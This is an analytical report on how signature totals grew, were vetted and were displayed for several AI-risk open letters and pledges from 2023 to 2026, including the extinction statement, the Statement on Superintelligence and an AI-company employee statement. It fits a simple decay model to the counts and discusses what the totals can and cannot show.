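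Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, signed to draw attention to AI's risks but doubted that the number of signatures mattered. He remarked that "A thousand signatures won't make a difference" and that regulators would. James Koppel, a software researcher who feared that AI could destroy humanity, saw more value in numbers and thought the letter was meant to bring as many people as possible together on some common ground. For someone with his view, a high total would be a sign that the letter was working, but it could equally suggest that one more name was no longer needed.

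These remarks fit the idea that expert signers care more about prominent names than about the total, but they are far too few to establish it. They are also weak evidence about the tens of thousands of people who signed later, most of whom nobody had approached personally.

### Do such letters stop near 30,000?

The Future of Life Institute lists 34,378 signatures on its open letter from AI and robotics researchers about autonomous weapons, which it dates to February 2016. That is only 8% more than the 31,810 on its pause letter. Vetting held back the pause letter's count, so the similar totals don't show that letters of this kind run out of signers at around 30,000, as they might if the institute reached much the same people each time.

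The institute's other letters don't support a natural limit near 30,000. Its index gives totals for ten letters, and the other eight range from 110 to 11,251 signatures. Two of those eight are also close together, with 5,720 signatures on the Asilomar AI Principles and 5,218 on a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, but that isn't good evidence of a natural limit of about 5,500. A couple of near matches are unsurprising among ten totals. The Statement on Superintelligence later far exceeded 30,000, with 134,015 signatures on the institute's site in August 2026.

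The match also depends on which count one uses. If over 50,000 people submitted their names to the pause letter, its published total stopped near 30,000 partly because of the institute's vetting, and looser rules would have left it well above the autonomous weapons letter's total. The two published totals were within 2% of each other in February 2026 but 8% apart a few months later, apparently without any change in how many people supported either letter.

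The institute plausibly still has a core audience that signs most of its letters, but this audience alone cannot determine the total. The autonomous weapons letter has more than six times as many signatures as the 2018 pledge, although they share an organiser and a subject. The best test would be to compare the names on the pause letter with those on the autonomous weapons letter. If most people signed both, the similar totals probably reflect the limits of the institute's reach. If few did, the similarity is a coincidence, and the institute found a largely new group of about 30,000 people in 2023.

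## The 2023 extinction statement: a short list of checked names

The extinction statement's page gives no total, so the figures here are counts of every name with a job title beside it, including those behind a "Show More" button. The Center for AI Safety's page listed 376 such signers on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release, and 689 on 4 October 2024.

| Date | Signers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
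| 30 May 2023 | More than 350 | Roose |
| 31 May 2023 | 376 | Count of the full list |
| 4 October 2024 | 689 | Count of the full list |
| 15 January 2026 | 50 shown | Count of a shortened list |

The drop to 50 names is only a change of layout. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety's page showed the first 49 names from the 2024 list, in the same order, followed by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. A program that counted names on the page would have recorded a 93% loss of signers, though probably nobody had withdrawn. The shorter list doesn't show whether the center was still adding people.

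None of these copies of the page shows a total. The copy from 31 May 2023 has a "9" above its list of 376 people, which is probably left over from the page's design. The surviving part of a March 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page has no total either. The center could have shown one for a while between these dates, but nothing suggests that it did.

Between the two full lists, 314 names appeared and one disappeared (Des Browne, a member of the House of Lords). Spread evenly over 16 months, the additions would average four or five a week, but names were probably added faster at first. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was not on the list on 31 May, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* mentioned him as a signer about a week after the launch.

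Other names came later. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu are listed as co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023. The Center for AI Safety seldom updates job titles (in January 2026 it still listed Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, a post he left in 2024), so both men probably signed in July or later. Daniel Cer, a DeepMind researcher, is on the October list but not on a 2024 printout of the center's page, most likely because staff were still adding people that year.

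A name's position doesn't show when the person signed. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and Bill Gates were not on the list on 31 May, but staff later placed them seventh and eighth, above hundreds of people who had signed before them.

### Who got onto the list

False names had appeared on the pause letter only two months earlier. The center's form required a work email address, a job title and an affiliation, and had a box to tick for "I am an AI scientist". The required fields alone would have turned away some people who could sign the pause letter in a minute, such as retirees with no work email address.

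Signers also had to confirm by email unless staff had been in personal contact with them. Some people overlooked the confirmation message until staff made it more noticeable. Staff separately investigated a few confirmed addresses that looked as though they might not belong to the person named.

The center also chose whose names to publish. According to someone who helped with the launch, staff set a standard for signers because they thought the statement would have more authority if everyone on the list met it. Deciding who met the standard was one of the main causes of delay.

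Judging by the list, signers needed professional standing but not fame. By 31 May, it included an assistant professor at Mendel University in Brno and a software engineer at DeepMind.

The delay annoyed some supporters. One researcher complained that no new names seemed to have appeared since before the announcement, so people who had signed at a friend's request couldn't find their names. The researcher also expected public attention to fade before staff caught up. The helper replied that staff had added some names since the launch and were working around the clock. Both accounts fit the counts, since the list had 376 names on 31 May, only slightly more than the roughly 350 reported the day before. The center later added its warning about delays, which appears on the 2024 copies of the page but not on the copy from 31 May 2023.

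The number of names on the page therefore depends on how many people submit the form, how many of them confirm, and how many of those the center accepts. The 314 additions could have come from 400 submissions, with nearly 80% getting through, or from 6,000, with about 5% getting through. If there were only 400, few people beyond those listed tried to sign, but if there were 6,000, the center could have listed several thousand people by lowering its standards.

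A flat count would be just as ambiguous. Eligible people might have stopped signing, staff might have stopped checking names, or the center might have decided that the list was long enough. The center partly set the upper limit itself, because it would never list genuine signers who fell below its bar. The pause letter's published total also lagged behind submissions, but genuine signers of that letter could expect to appear eventually.

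The professional labels also need some care, because signers probably chose their own by ticking a box on the form. On 31 May, 161 of the 376 signers (43%) were listed under "AI Scientists", and nearly everyone else under "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei, who ran Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were listed as AI scientists, but Altman was not. By October 2024, the AI scientists list included a director of marketing science at Meta, while a professor of computer science at Wuhan University was listed under "Other Notable Figures".

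### Names in place of a number

The Center for AI Safety's launch release describes the signers by their distinctions and gives no signature count. They include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and the two most cited computer scientists. The release mentions the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic near the top. The list of signers also mixes company leaders with academics, and its first five names are Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei.

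That mixture of signers gave readers evidence that a total could not. A chief executive who warns that his own industry's product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interests, so the warning is harder to dismiss. But comments under *Statement on AI Extinction* describe a common suspicion that the AI companies wanted heavy regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Other commenters replied that most of the signers were academics, who had no such motive.

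The list supports that reply as far as employment goes. On 31 May, 58 of the 376 signers (15%) worked for one of the three companies. But the commenters also suggested that academics might sign because a distant danger could divert attention from harms they were already contributing to, a motive that employment data can't confirm or rule out.

A short list of prominent people also draws attention to who is missing, whereas few reporters would have searched for missing names among the pause letter's 30,000. According to the release, no leaders from Meta had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face.

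Reporters had no total to copy, so they gave different figures. Roose and Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave more than 350 signers. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, gave 350, and IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) gave "350+" a few days later. CIO Dive reported more than 300, while ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* mentioned only dozens. DW gave no number and described the signers in the order they appeared on the page.

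The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) gave one exact figure, reporting that 38 of the signers were from Google DeepMind. The next day's list has 33 people from DeepMind and five from elsewhere at Google, so 38 is probably the total for all of Google.

Roose and Goudarzi also used the pause letter's outdated launch figure of more than 1,000 signatures, which made it look as if that letter had about three times as many signatures as the new statement, when it had closer to 80 times as many.

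The short list still got the attention of governments. The center's newsletter, which said only that there were hundreds of signers, quoted Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, as responding, "The government is looking very carefully at this." But the heads of the three AI companies had met President Biden earlier in May, and politicians would probably have listened to them without any list, so this response doesn't show that a few hundred well-chosen signers achieve more than 30,000 others.

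### Growth without a counter

The list grew by 83% in 16 months without a displayed total, so a letter can evidently keep gaining signers without one. But visitors could still see that the list was long, and many had probably read in the news that more than 350 people had signed.

Comparing the statement with the pause letter would show little about the effect of counters, because the two also differed in wording and in who could sign. If the center had displayed a counter beside its list, the total would still have been far below 30,000.

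The lists are more useful for studying how colleagues influence each other. Granovetter's example of the man who gives his friends double weight suggests that people should be more willing to sign when they recognise names from their own workplace. This table compares growth at the three AI companies with growth everywhere else, and includes people who also had a university post.

| Employer | 31 May 2023 | 4 October 2024 | Increase |
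|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 | 94% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 | 93% |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 318 | 581 | 83% |

The number of signers from the three companies rose from 58 to 108, an increase of 86%. The number of other signers grew at almost the same rate, so there is no clear sign that seeing colleagues' names on the list drew in many more employees. This evidence is weak, because the statement had circulated inside several labs before publication, and the keenest employees may already have signed by then. The center may also have checked lab employees faster, or accepted them more readily, than people it had never heard of.

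Signers also cluster somewhat by university. On 31 May the list had 11 people from the University of Toronto, including Hinton. A Toronto professor who opened the page would have seen many familiar names and might have signed because of them, but one of the 11 could instead have emailed the rest. Further down, nine physicists and astronomers from different universities appear in a row. Either staff grouped them by subject or the center sent its invitations one field at a time, and neither explanation involves visitors reacting to the names on the page.

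The delay in publishing names could help to separate these explanations. Suppose a Toronto professor signed on a Tuesday and her name went up on Friday. She could tell her colleagues from Tuesday, but visitors could see her name only from Friday. If the center kept both dates for every signer, researchers could check whether signatures from the same department increased after the first date or only after the second. An increase that began when names went up would suggest that the list encouraged people to sign. Some signers would wait to see their names online before telling anyone, which would make the two explanations harder to tell apart. With only a few hundred signers across many institutions, researchers could also detect only a large effect.

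Because the center published individual names, people can also ask signers whether they still agree. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, explained soon after the launch that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". His name was still on the list in October 2024. thezvi thought many people had become much worse on AI risk since 2023, so he thought it would be interesting to ask the signers to reaffirm the statement. The center could do that fairly easily, because there were a few hundred signers and all had given a work address. The result would show how much of the list reflected current opinion.

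## The Statement on Superintelligence: rapid growth and a total that later fell

The Statement on Superintelligence gained more than 15,000 signatures in less than a day and more than 120,000 in about six weeks, but in the spring of 2026 its page showed only about 70,000. The page doesn't explain the drop, which makes it harder to tell how quickly the total really grew.

### From 800 names to 120,000

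Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 12:01 a.m. in New York (4:01 a.m. UTC) on 22 October, so an embargo probably ended at midnight. The institute's own launch release, by Hardin, does not help establish the timing because it is now dated 27 March 2026.

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signers on launch day. Most of them were probably on the launch list, and they make up only about 1% of even the lower total from 2026. Nearly everyone who signed the superintelligence statement therefore did so during open sign-on, when the page could show them a total. By contrast, the extinction statement launched with about half as many names as its list had 16 months later. Of the three letters, a counter had the most opportunity to influence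 people with the superintelligence statement.

News stories again gave numbers that soon went out of date. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported more than 1,300 signers, and The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. At 6:10 p.m. on launch day, the institute posted that the statement had over 15,000 signers. That was 14 hours after the launch if the time is in UTC, or 21 hours if in California time.

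The next three counts are harder to date. TPUSA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures in an article that refers to the launch day only as "Wednesday", so it probably came out within a week of the launch. thezvi gave 32,214 in a post published by 27 October, when another blog copied it. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in a newsletter that also covers OpenAI's restructuring, which the company announced on 28 October.

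The Future of Life Institute's October newsletter gives the number of signatures as "almost 65,000" in the text and "over 65,000" in the headline. It dates from about 31 October, because it gives readers three weeks to apply for a fellowship with a 21 November deadline. A later issue, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, reports more than 120,000 signatures "in just over one month". It went out at the very end of November or in early December, because it describes a contest with a 30 November deadline as closed.

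| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, launch | More than 800 | The Nation Thailand |
| 22 October, 6:10 p.m. | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| By about 27 October | More than 29,000 | TPUSA |
| By 27 October | 32,214 | thezvi |
| About 29 October | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| About 31 October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| About 1 December | More than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute |
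| By February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |
| April 2026 | 70,008 | The statement's own site |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, on the statement's own site |

Because several dates are uncertain by a few days, daily rates are only meaningful over the longer intervals.

| Interval | New signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | About 14,000 | About 14,000 |
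| 22 to 31 October | About 50,000 | About 5,600 |
| 31 October to 1 December | About 55,000 | About 1,800 |
| 1 December to February 2026 | About 14,000 | Roughly 160 to 230 |

There may have been a second surge in signing within October, depending on when thezvi took the count of 32,214 reported in a blog post. If the count was taken on 27 October, signing averaged about 3,400 a day up to then and about 8,200 a day from then until the end of the month. If it was taken on 24 October, signing slowed from about 8,600 a day before the count to 4,700 a day after it. The two averages are equal for a count taken on about 25 October.

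Press coverage, a video and new famous signers could help explain a late burst of signatures, if there was one. The institute's newsletter lists coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post. It also promotes a video in which the YouTube channel Siliconversations explained the statement and asked viewers to sign. A popular video can send thousands of people to a page days after news coverage ends. The launch release mentions five Nobel laureates and the newsletter at the end of the month mentions eight, so a visitor on 31 October saw more famous names and a larger total than a visitor on 22 October.

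The institute's existing followers cannot account for all this growth. Its newsletter had just over 65,000 subscribers when it announced 120,000 signatures, so even if every subscriber had signed, nearly half of the signatures would have come from other people.

### Betting on the Halloween total

People could also bet play money on the total through the Manifold question *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween*. They chose among five ranges for the count at 23:59 UTC on 31 October. Manifold settled the question on 2 November in favour of 30,000 to 99,999.

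| Range | Final price |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 to 99,999 | 98% |
| 100,000 to 299,999 | 0.9% |
| 300,000 to 999,999 | 0.5% |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The result is consistent with the institute's figure of almost 65,000, but it would be equally consistent with 35,000 or 95,000. The final prices are poor evidence of how well anyone had predicted the growth, since by the end traders could read the total on the page. Prices from 22 or 23 October would be more useful, because they would show whether traders who saw 15,000 signatures on the first day expected a quick plateau or several hundred thousand more. Even then, few traders had much at stake, as the most successful one made a profit of only 37 units of play money.

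The market's rules also define the total as the number at the top of the page, including Ekō's petition. So the displayed total already included Ekō's signatures in October 2025, as it still did in July 2026.

### Fitting the attention-decay formula

The counts allow a rough test of the attention-decay formula, N(t) = L(1 − exp(−t/T)). It has two unknowns, the final total L and the decay time T, so two counts are enough to find them. Take 65,000 signatures on day 10 and 120,000 on day 40, and write x for exp(−10/T). Then

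65,000 = L(1 − x) and 120,000 = L(1 − x⁴).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L and leaves

1 + x + x² + x³ = 120,000/65,000 ≈ 1.846.

The solution is x ≈ 0.489, so T is about 14 days and L is 65,000/(1 − 0.489), or about 127,000. With these values, daily visits to the page would have fallen to 37% of their earlier level every two weeks.

| Time since launch | Formula | Reported |
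|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8,800 | More than 15,000, in less than a day |
| 7 days | 50,100 | More than 50,000 |
| 10 days | 65,000 | Almost 65,000 (used for the fit) |
| 40 days | 120,000 | More than 120,000 (used for the fit) |
| February 2026 | 127,000 | 134,015 |

The close match on day 7 is weak evidence, because almost any smooth curve through the two October counts would fit well between them. Even a straight line from 15,000 on day 1 to 65,000 on day 10 gives about 48,000 on day 7, which is nearly as close, though a constant rate of signing is implausible.

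The formula is clearly wrong for the first day, when it gives little more than half the number of signatures the institute reported. The launch list accounts for only about 800 of the missing signatures. Perhaps the people who heard first were unusually keen and a larger share of them signed, or perhaps visits fell very steeply after the first day and more slowly later. Wu and Huberman's study of a news-sharing site suggests the second pattern, since it found that attention faded more slowly than an exponential.

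The February total is about 5% higher than the formula's upper limit, which also seems to suggest a slower fade, though rounding could explain the whole gap. If "120,000+" meant 125,000, the same calculation gives T as about 15 days and L as about 135,000, which fits the February total. The first-day discrepancy remains, since the new values give only about 8,600 signatures after one day.

Like any growth curve, this one can't separate the effect of fading attention from any effect of the signature counter. A more basic problem is that the totals used in the fit may include signatures the institute would no longer count.

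### Where did 64,000 signatures go?

The institute shows the statement's total on the statement's own site, where people sign, and on a small card that advertises the statement beneath other letters on the institute's main site. In a copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) from 4 December 2025, the card shows 106,385, although the institute had announced more than 120,000 at about the same time. The total passes 106,385 in mid-November on the fitted curve, so the card was probably about two weeks out of date, which suggests that it does not update continuously.

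By February 2026, the card on the Future of Life Institute's site showed 134,015 signatures, and it showed the same number in June and December. The statement's own site showed 70,008 in April and 71,390 in July, an increase of 1,382, or roughly 15 a day. The unchanged number on the card is almost certainly out of date.

If the card copied its figure from the statement's site, the total there fell by about 64,000 (48%) before April 2026, probably after early December, when the Future of Life Institute was still advertising 120,000. The institute has offered no explanation on the statement's page. Its December newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), gave no new total, and its summaries of later issues, up to November 2026, don't mention one either.

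The total may have fallen because the institute removed names that turned out to be fake, duplicate or unconfirmed. If its usual checks applied to this statement from the start, they must have let through a very large number of bad entries. But the institute describes those checks on its main site, and the statement's separate site may have counted people as soon as they submitted the form.

The institute may also have changed how it counts Ekō's signatures. The July total includes 5,000 of them, or 7%, a round number that looks more like a figure entered by hand than a live count. For Ekō to explain the whole drop, the earlier total would have needed to include about 69,000 signatures from its petition. Some supporters did promote the petition to the wider public, including Greg Colbourn, who commented under plex's announcement the day after launch. He urged people to share "the global petition"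 widely and to use a separate version if they wanted their names to be public. But Ekō's true count at the time is unknown. The institute might have cut Ekō's contribution because the checks were lighter, or capped it, or never included more than 5,000.

Alternatively, one of the displayed totals may have been wrong. The winter total was 1.9 times the April total, about what the website would show if it counted most signatures twice. The error could equally be in the April total, for example if the site stopped loading some signatures after a redesign. In that case, nobody removed any signatures, and the true total is higher than the one displayed.

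A copy of the statement's page from January 2026 would help distinguish between these explanations, because the note about Ekō beneath the total would show whether Ekō's share had shrunk. The list of names would be shorter if bad entries had been removed, but not if the lower total was a display error. The institute could also explain the drop itself.

The cards also suggest that the pause letter did not lose 1,895 signatures when its total appeared to drop from 33,705 to 31,810 between February and May 2026. Its card already showed 31,810 on 4 December 2025, though Gizmodo's article about the superintelligence statement had put the letter at more than 33,000. The simplest explanation is that the institute's site showed a current total and an older one at the same time. The superintelligence statement differs because its lower total appears on the page where people sign.

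### What the fall does to the growth curve

If the institute later rejected the same share of signatures from every day, each count in the fit would shrink by about 48%. L would fall to around 66,000, but T would still be 14 days, so the conclusion about how fast interest faded would not change.

If instead all the October signatures were real and the missing ones arrived in November or later, the statement would have had 65,000 real signatures on day 10 and only about 5,000 more to come. Fitting the formula to an upper limit of 70,000 gives a T of 3.8 days. Interest would have faded almost four times as fast, and the real total would have levelled off in early November, while the total on the page was still rising by well over a thousand a day.

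This second curve fits the first day better, giving about 16,000 signatures after 24 hours. The original fit gave 8,800, and the institute reported 15,000 or more. The second curve also reaches thezvi's 32,214 on 24 October, well before the latest possible date. These results weakly suggest that the later signatures were the doubtful ones, but a surge of genuine signers in November, perhaps from another video, would also make a single exponential fit badly.

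The fall also narrows the statement's lead over the pause letter, from about four times as many signatures at 134,015 to a little over twice as many at 71,390. The institute's 65,000 newsletter subscribers could in principle have supplied most of the lower total, so that total would no longer prove that the statement reached far beyond the institute's usual audience.

The fall might still be useful to researchers, because a sudden change in a displayed total can reveal whether the number affects people's decisions to sign. If the total dropped overnight, visitors the day before saw a number nearly twice as large as visitors the day after.

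But few people were still signing. If 5% of visitors normally sign, as assumed earlier, researchers would need about 6,700 visitors before the change and 6,700 after it to detect a drop to 4%. At 15 signatures a day, that would take about three weeks on each side. Detecting an effect half that size would take about three months on each side, by which time the news would have changed. People who visited months after the launch may also differ from those who came in the first week. Anyone who clicked through from the card would have seen 134,015 first and then a much smaller number, which could look like a collapse in support.

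### How much weight the number can bear

Supporters drew conclusions from the total almost immediately. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the breadth of the signers "demonstrates that opinions are changing". The signers were a broad group that included both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. But a larger total than in 2023 doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. The statement is much shorter than the pause letter and asks for something different, and the institute collected signatures through a partner as well as its own site.

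The institute's own poll suggests that the signature total depends little on how many people agree with the statement. In the poll, as TPUSA reported, 64% of American adults, or about 170 million people, either wanted no superhuman AI at all or wanted developers to hold off until someone had proved it safe and controllable. Even if every signer had been American, 134,015 signatures would be fewer than one for every thousand of those people. The total was limited by how many people heard of the statement and cared enough to fill in a form. Signing also takes more commitment than answering a poll, so many of the 64% might not have signed if asked.

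Dean Ball and the blogger Scott Alexander argued partly about whether a count of signatures on such a vague statement is useful. Ball called the statement counterproductive and thought an effective ban would need a global body with enormous power. Alexander replied that a vague statement can establish common knowledge that many people care, and that specific plans can come later.

For Alexander's purpose, a large total is valuable even though signers disagree about the details, just as the size of a crowd at a march matters even if the marchers want different laws. The total is much less useful to someone designing a law, because it doesn't show how many of the 134,015 signers would accept specific measures, such as an international inspectorate or a licence for large data centres.

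Ball also told Alexander that he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about proving safety first bothered him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had imagined that the authors added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. thezvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. The exchange shows how hard it is to predict which wording will attract the most signers. A qualifying clause could bring in cautious people while putting off others, and the total counts only those who signed.

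Employees of AI companies may also sign to protect colleagues who already have. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges safety researchers at these companies to add their names, because each new signature leaves colleagues who have signed less exposed. This motive differs from Granovetter's thresholds, in which people wait for others to go first. The benefit depends on how many signers work at the same laboratory, so a fourth name at a laboratory with three signers makes a visible difference, even though one more among 120,000 does not. The form also lets people add up to 600 characters beside their name to explain what they do and don't endorse, which partly answers Ball's worry for individual signers, although the total doesn't reflect those explanations.

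The campaign did not always rely on the exact number. In ready-made material for social media, the Future of Life Institute's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* invites people to "join thousands of individuals", which is true whether the total is 15,000, 134,015 or 71,390. People who arrived through those posts learned the exact total only when they opened the page. At least one supporter, a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, valued signing early more than being part of a large crowd and was proud to have been among the first thousand, which was possible only on the first day.

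## Letters and pledges with a known group size or a stated target

Seven hundred signatures would be a small total for a letter open to the whole public. If all the signers were American adults, they would be about one in every 380,000, and nobody could tell from the total what the rest thought. But at a company with 770 employees, 700 signers would be 91% of the staff, a large majority even if the other 70 people strongly disagreed.

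Group size also matters to someone deciding whether to sign. An employee who sees that 700 of her 770 colleagues have signed knows that most of her team has probably signed, and that people may notice if her name is missing. Someone who saw 30,000 signatures on the pause letter couldn't tell whether any colleagues had signed, and could decline without anyone knowing. A stated target also makes a total more informative by showing how many more people the organisers need.

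### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's former president. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reports that Microsoft had assured the signers of jobs in a new subsidiary under the two men.

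The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early count of 505 signers out of 700 employees, or 72%. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the staff at about 770, which lowers the share to 66%. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* has an update marked 11:45 a.m. but doesn't give the time zone. Martha, in *Over 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten to Resign Unless Board Steps Down*, gives a count for about 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives a count for the end of the day.

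| Monday 20 November 2023 | Signers | Share of 770 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early count | 505 | 66% | Swisher, in Engadget |
| 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% | Maginative |
| About 5:10 p.m. Eastern | About 734 | 95% | Martha |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

By the end of the day only 23 employees had not signed, so the total had to level off. None of the three main letters came close to running out of possible signers.

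The first 500 or so signers resemble a launch list, since they signed before reporters published any count. But they may have been able to see earlier signers' names if they were signing a shared document. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* reports that Brockman said the rush of support temporarily crashed Google Docs. The crash could have held back the count for a while, as vetting did for the pause letter.

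There is little direct evidence that colleagues' signatures persuaded later signers. The forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* contains guesses by outsiders, not testimony from staff. One contributor imagined a growing sense at the company that signing was "just what an OpenAI employee does". Another suggested that each new signature would give the remaining employees less financial reason to stay, because OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that would lose value as more people threatened to leave. Both explanations are plausible, and both depend on the number of signers.

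Those pressures make the letter a poor guide to how people respond to a public letter about AI risk. The employees' income and working lives were at stake, and their threat to quit was powerful only if a large share of them signed. Anyone who refused might soon have had to work for Altman again, and by Wednesday Michigan Public (2023) was reporting his return. A visitor to the pause letter's page had no comparable reason to sign because others had.

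### The July 2026 statement by AI company employees

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of several leading AI companies, published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

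Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the statement, gives a post-launch count of about 1,337 signers in *Import AI 467*. On launch day, Washenko (2026) reported a thousand signers in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, and Stan (2026) gave the exact figure of 1,134 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The next day, thezvi counted 90 more in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Later counts appear in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Fortune (2026).

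| Date in 2026 | Signers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | Stan |
| 29 July | 1,171 | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 29 July | 1,224 | thezvi |
| 30 July | 1,273 | Le360 |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison |
| Probably August | About 1,337 | Clark |
| 9 September | More than 1,300 | Fortune |

About 85% of the 1,337 signers had signed by the end of launch day. Many of them probably signed before the page was public, since the earliest reports already gave a total of about a thousand. The displayed total could have influenced anyone who signed later that day, once the page was public, and the 200 or so people who signed after launch day.

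On 29 July the statement's page showed the total of 1,171 in the headline, below the text, and above the list of signers. The list opened with 20 mostly senior people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and visitors had to click to see more. The page did not give the number of people who work at these companies.

Thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who estimated on launch day what share of staff had signed by dividing the number of signers by the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

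| Company | Staff | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are approximate. Trask found the signers by searching the page for each company's name, which might also have picked up mentions in comments. A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has slightly fewer signers from each company (533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google). It also has 62 from Meta. The Google signers include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so the share for DeepMind alone must be lower than 1.9%.

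The organisers displayed the total of 1,171 employees, which sounds more impressive than "about 4% of employees", though both figures are accurate. The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. Some may not have wanted to sign in public, and others may never have got round to it.

akrolsmir's copy contains 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones (24%), whose entries give only an employer. Anonymous signing lets people who fear for their careers add to the total, including people like the AI company employee who told Tegmark privately about such fears. But colleagues can't ask an anonymous signer why they signed, and they can't tell whether it is someone they respect. For these signers, the count by employer is the only social information the list provides.

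Signing was probably safer than signing an ordinary protest letter. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of the two companies made up 863 of the 1,134 signers on launch day (76%). The endorsements may have encouraged them to sign, but Anthropic in particular may employ more people who already worried about the pace of AI.

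The wording also mattered. Dean Ball had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence but later joined OpenAI and signed this statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The extinction and superintelligence statements had a similar stated purpose, but this list names the companies whose staff would have to coordinate.

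### A march that needs 100,000 pledges

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, visitors can sign a conditional pledge, the *March to Stop Superintelligence*. They promise to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence if 100,000 people make the same pledge. If the pledges reach that number, the organisers will schedule the march and aim to give at least a month's notice. If not, they will try other strategies. Unlike many government petitions, the pledge has no deadline.

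On 31 May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. It also showed that 1,896 people had signed up to be notified, an option for those who don't want to commit.

The condition should remove one reason to wait for others. Someone who would march only in a crowd of 100,000 can safely pledge when the total is 10, because the pledge isn't binding if too few people join. In theory, the current total shouldn't matter to that person.

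In *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, Raemon (2026), who designed the page, asked readers to help push the count over 1,000. There were 711 pledges at the time, in about February. Raemon thought 1,000 was the lowest number at which people would start to believe that the march might happen, which would give it more chance of "snowballing".

The count passed 1,000, but it took three or four months to rise from 711 to 1,056, an average of only three or four pledges a day. At that rate, reaching the target would take at least another 70 years. The pace could change, because Raemon described the page as a low-effort experiment that the organisers might later promote much harder. The total may also have passed 1,000 only shortly before the end of May, which would have left little time for the milestone to attract more signers.

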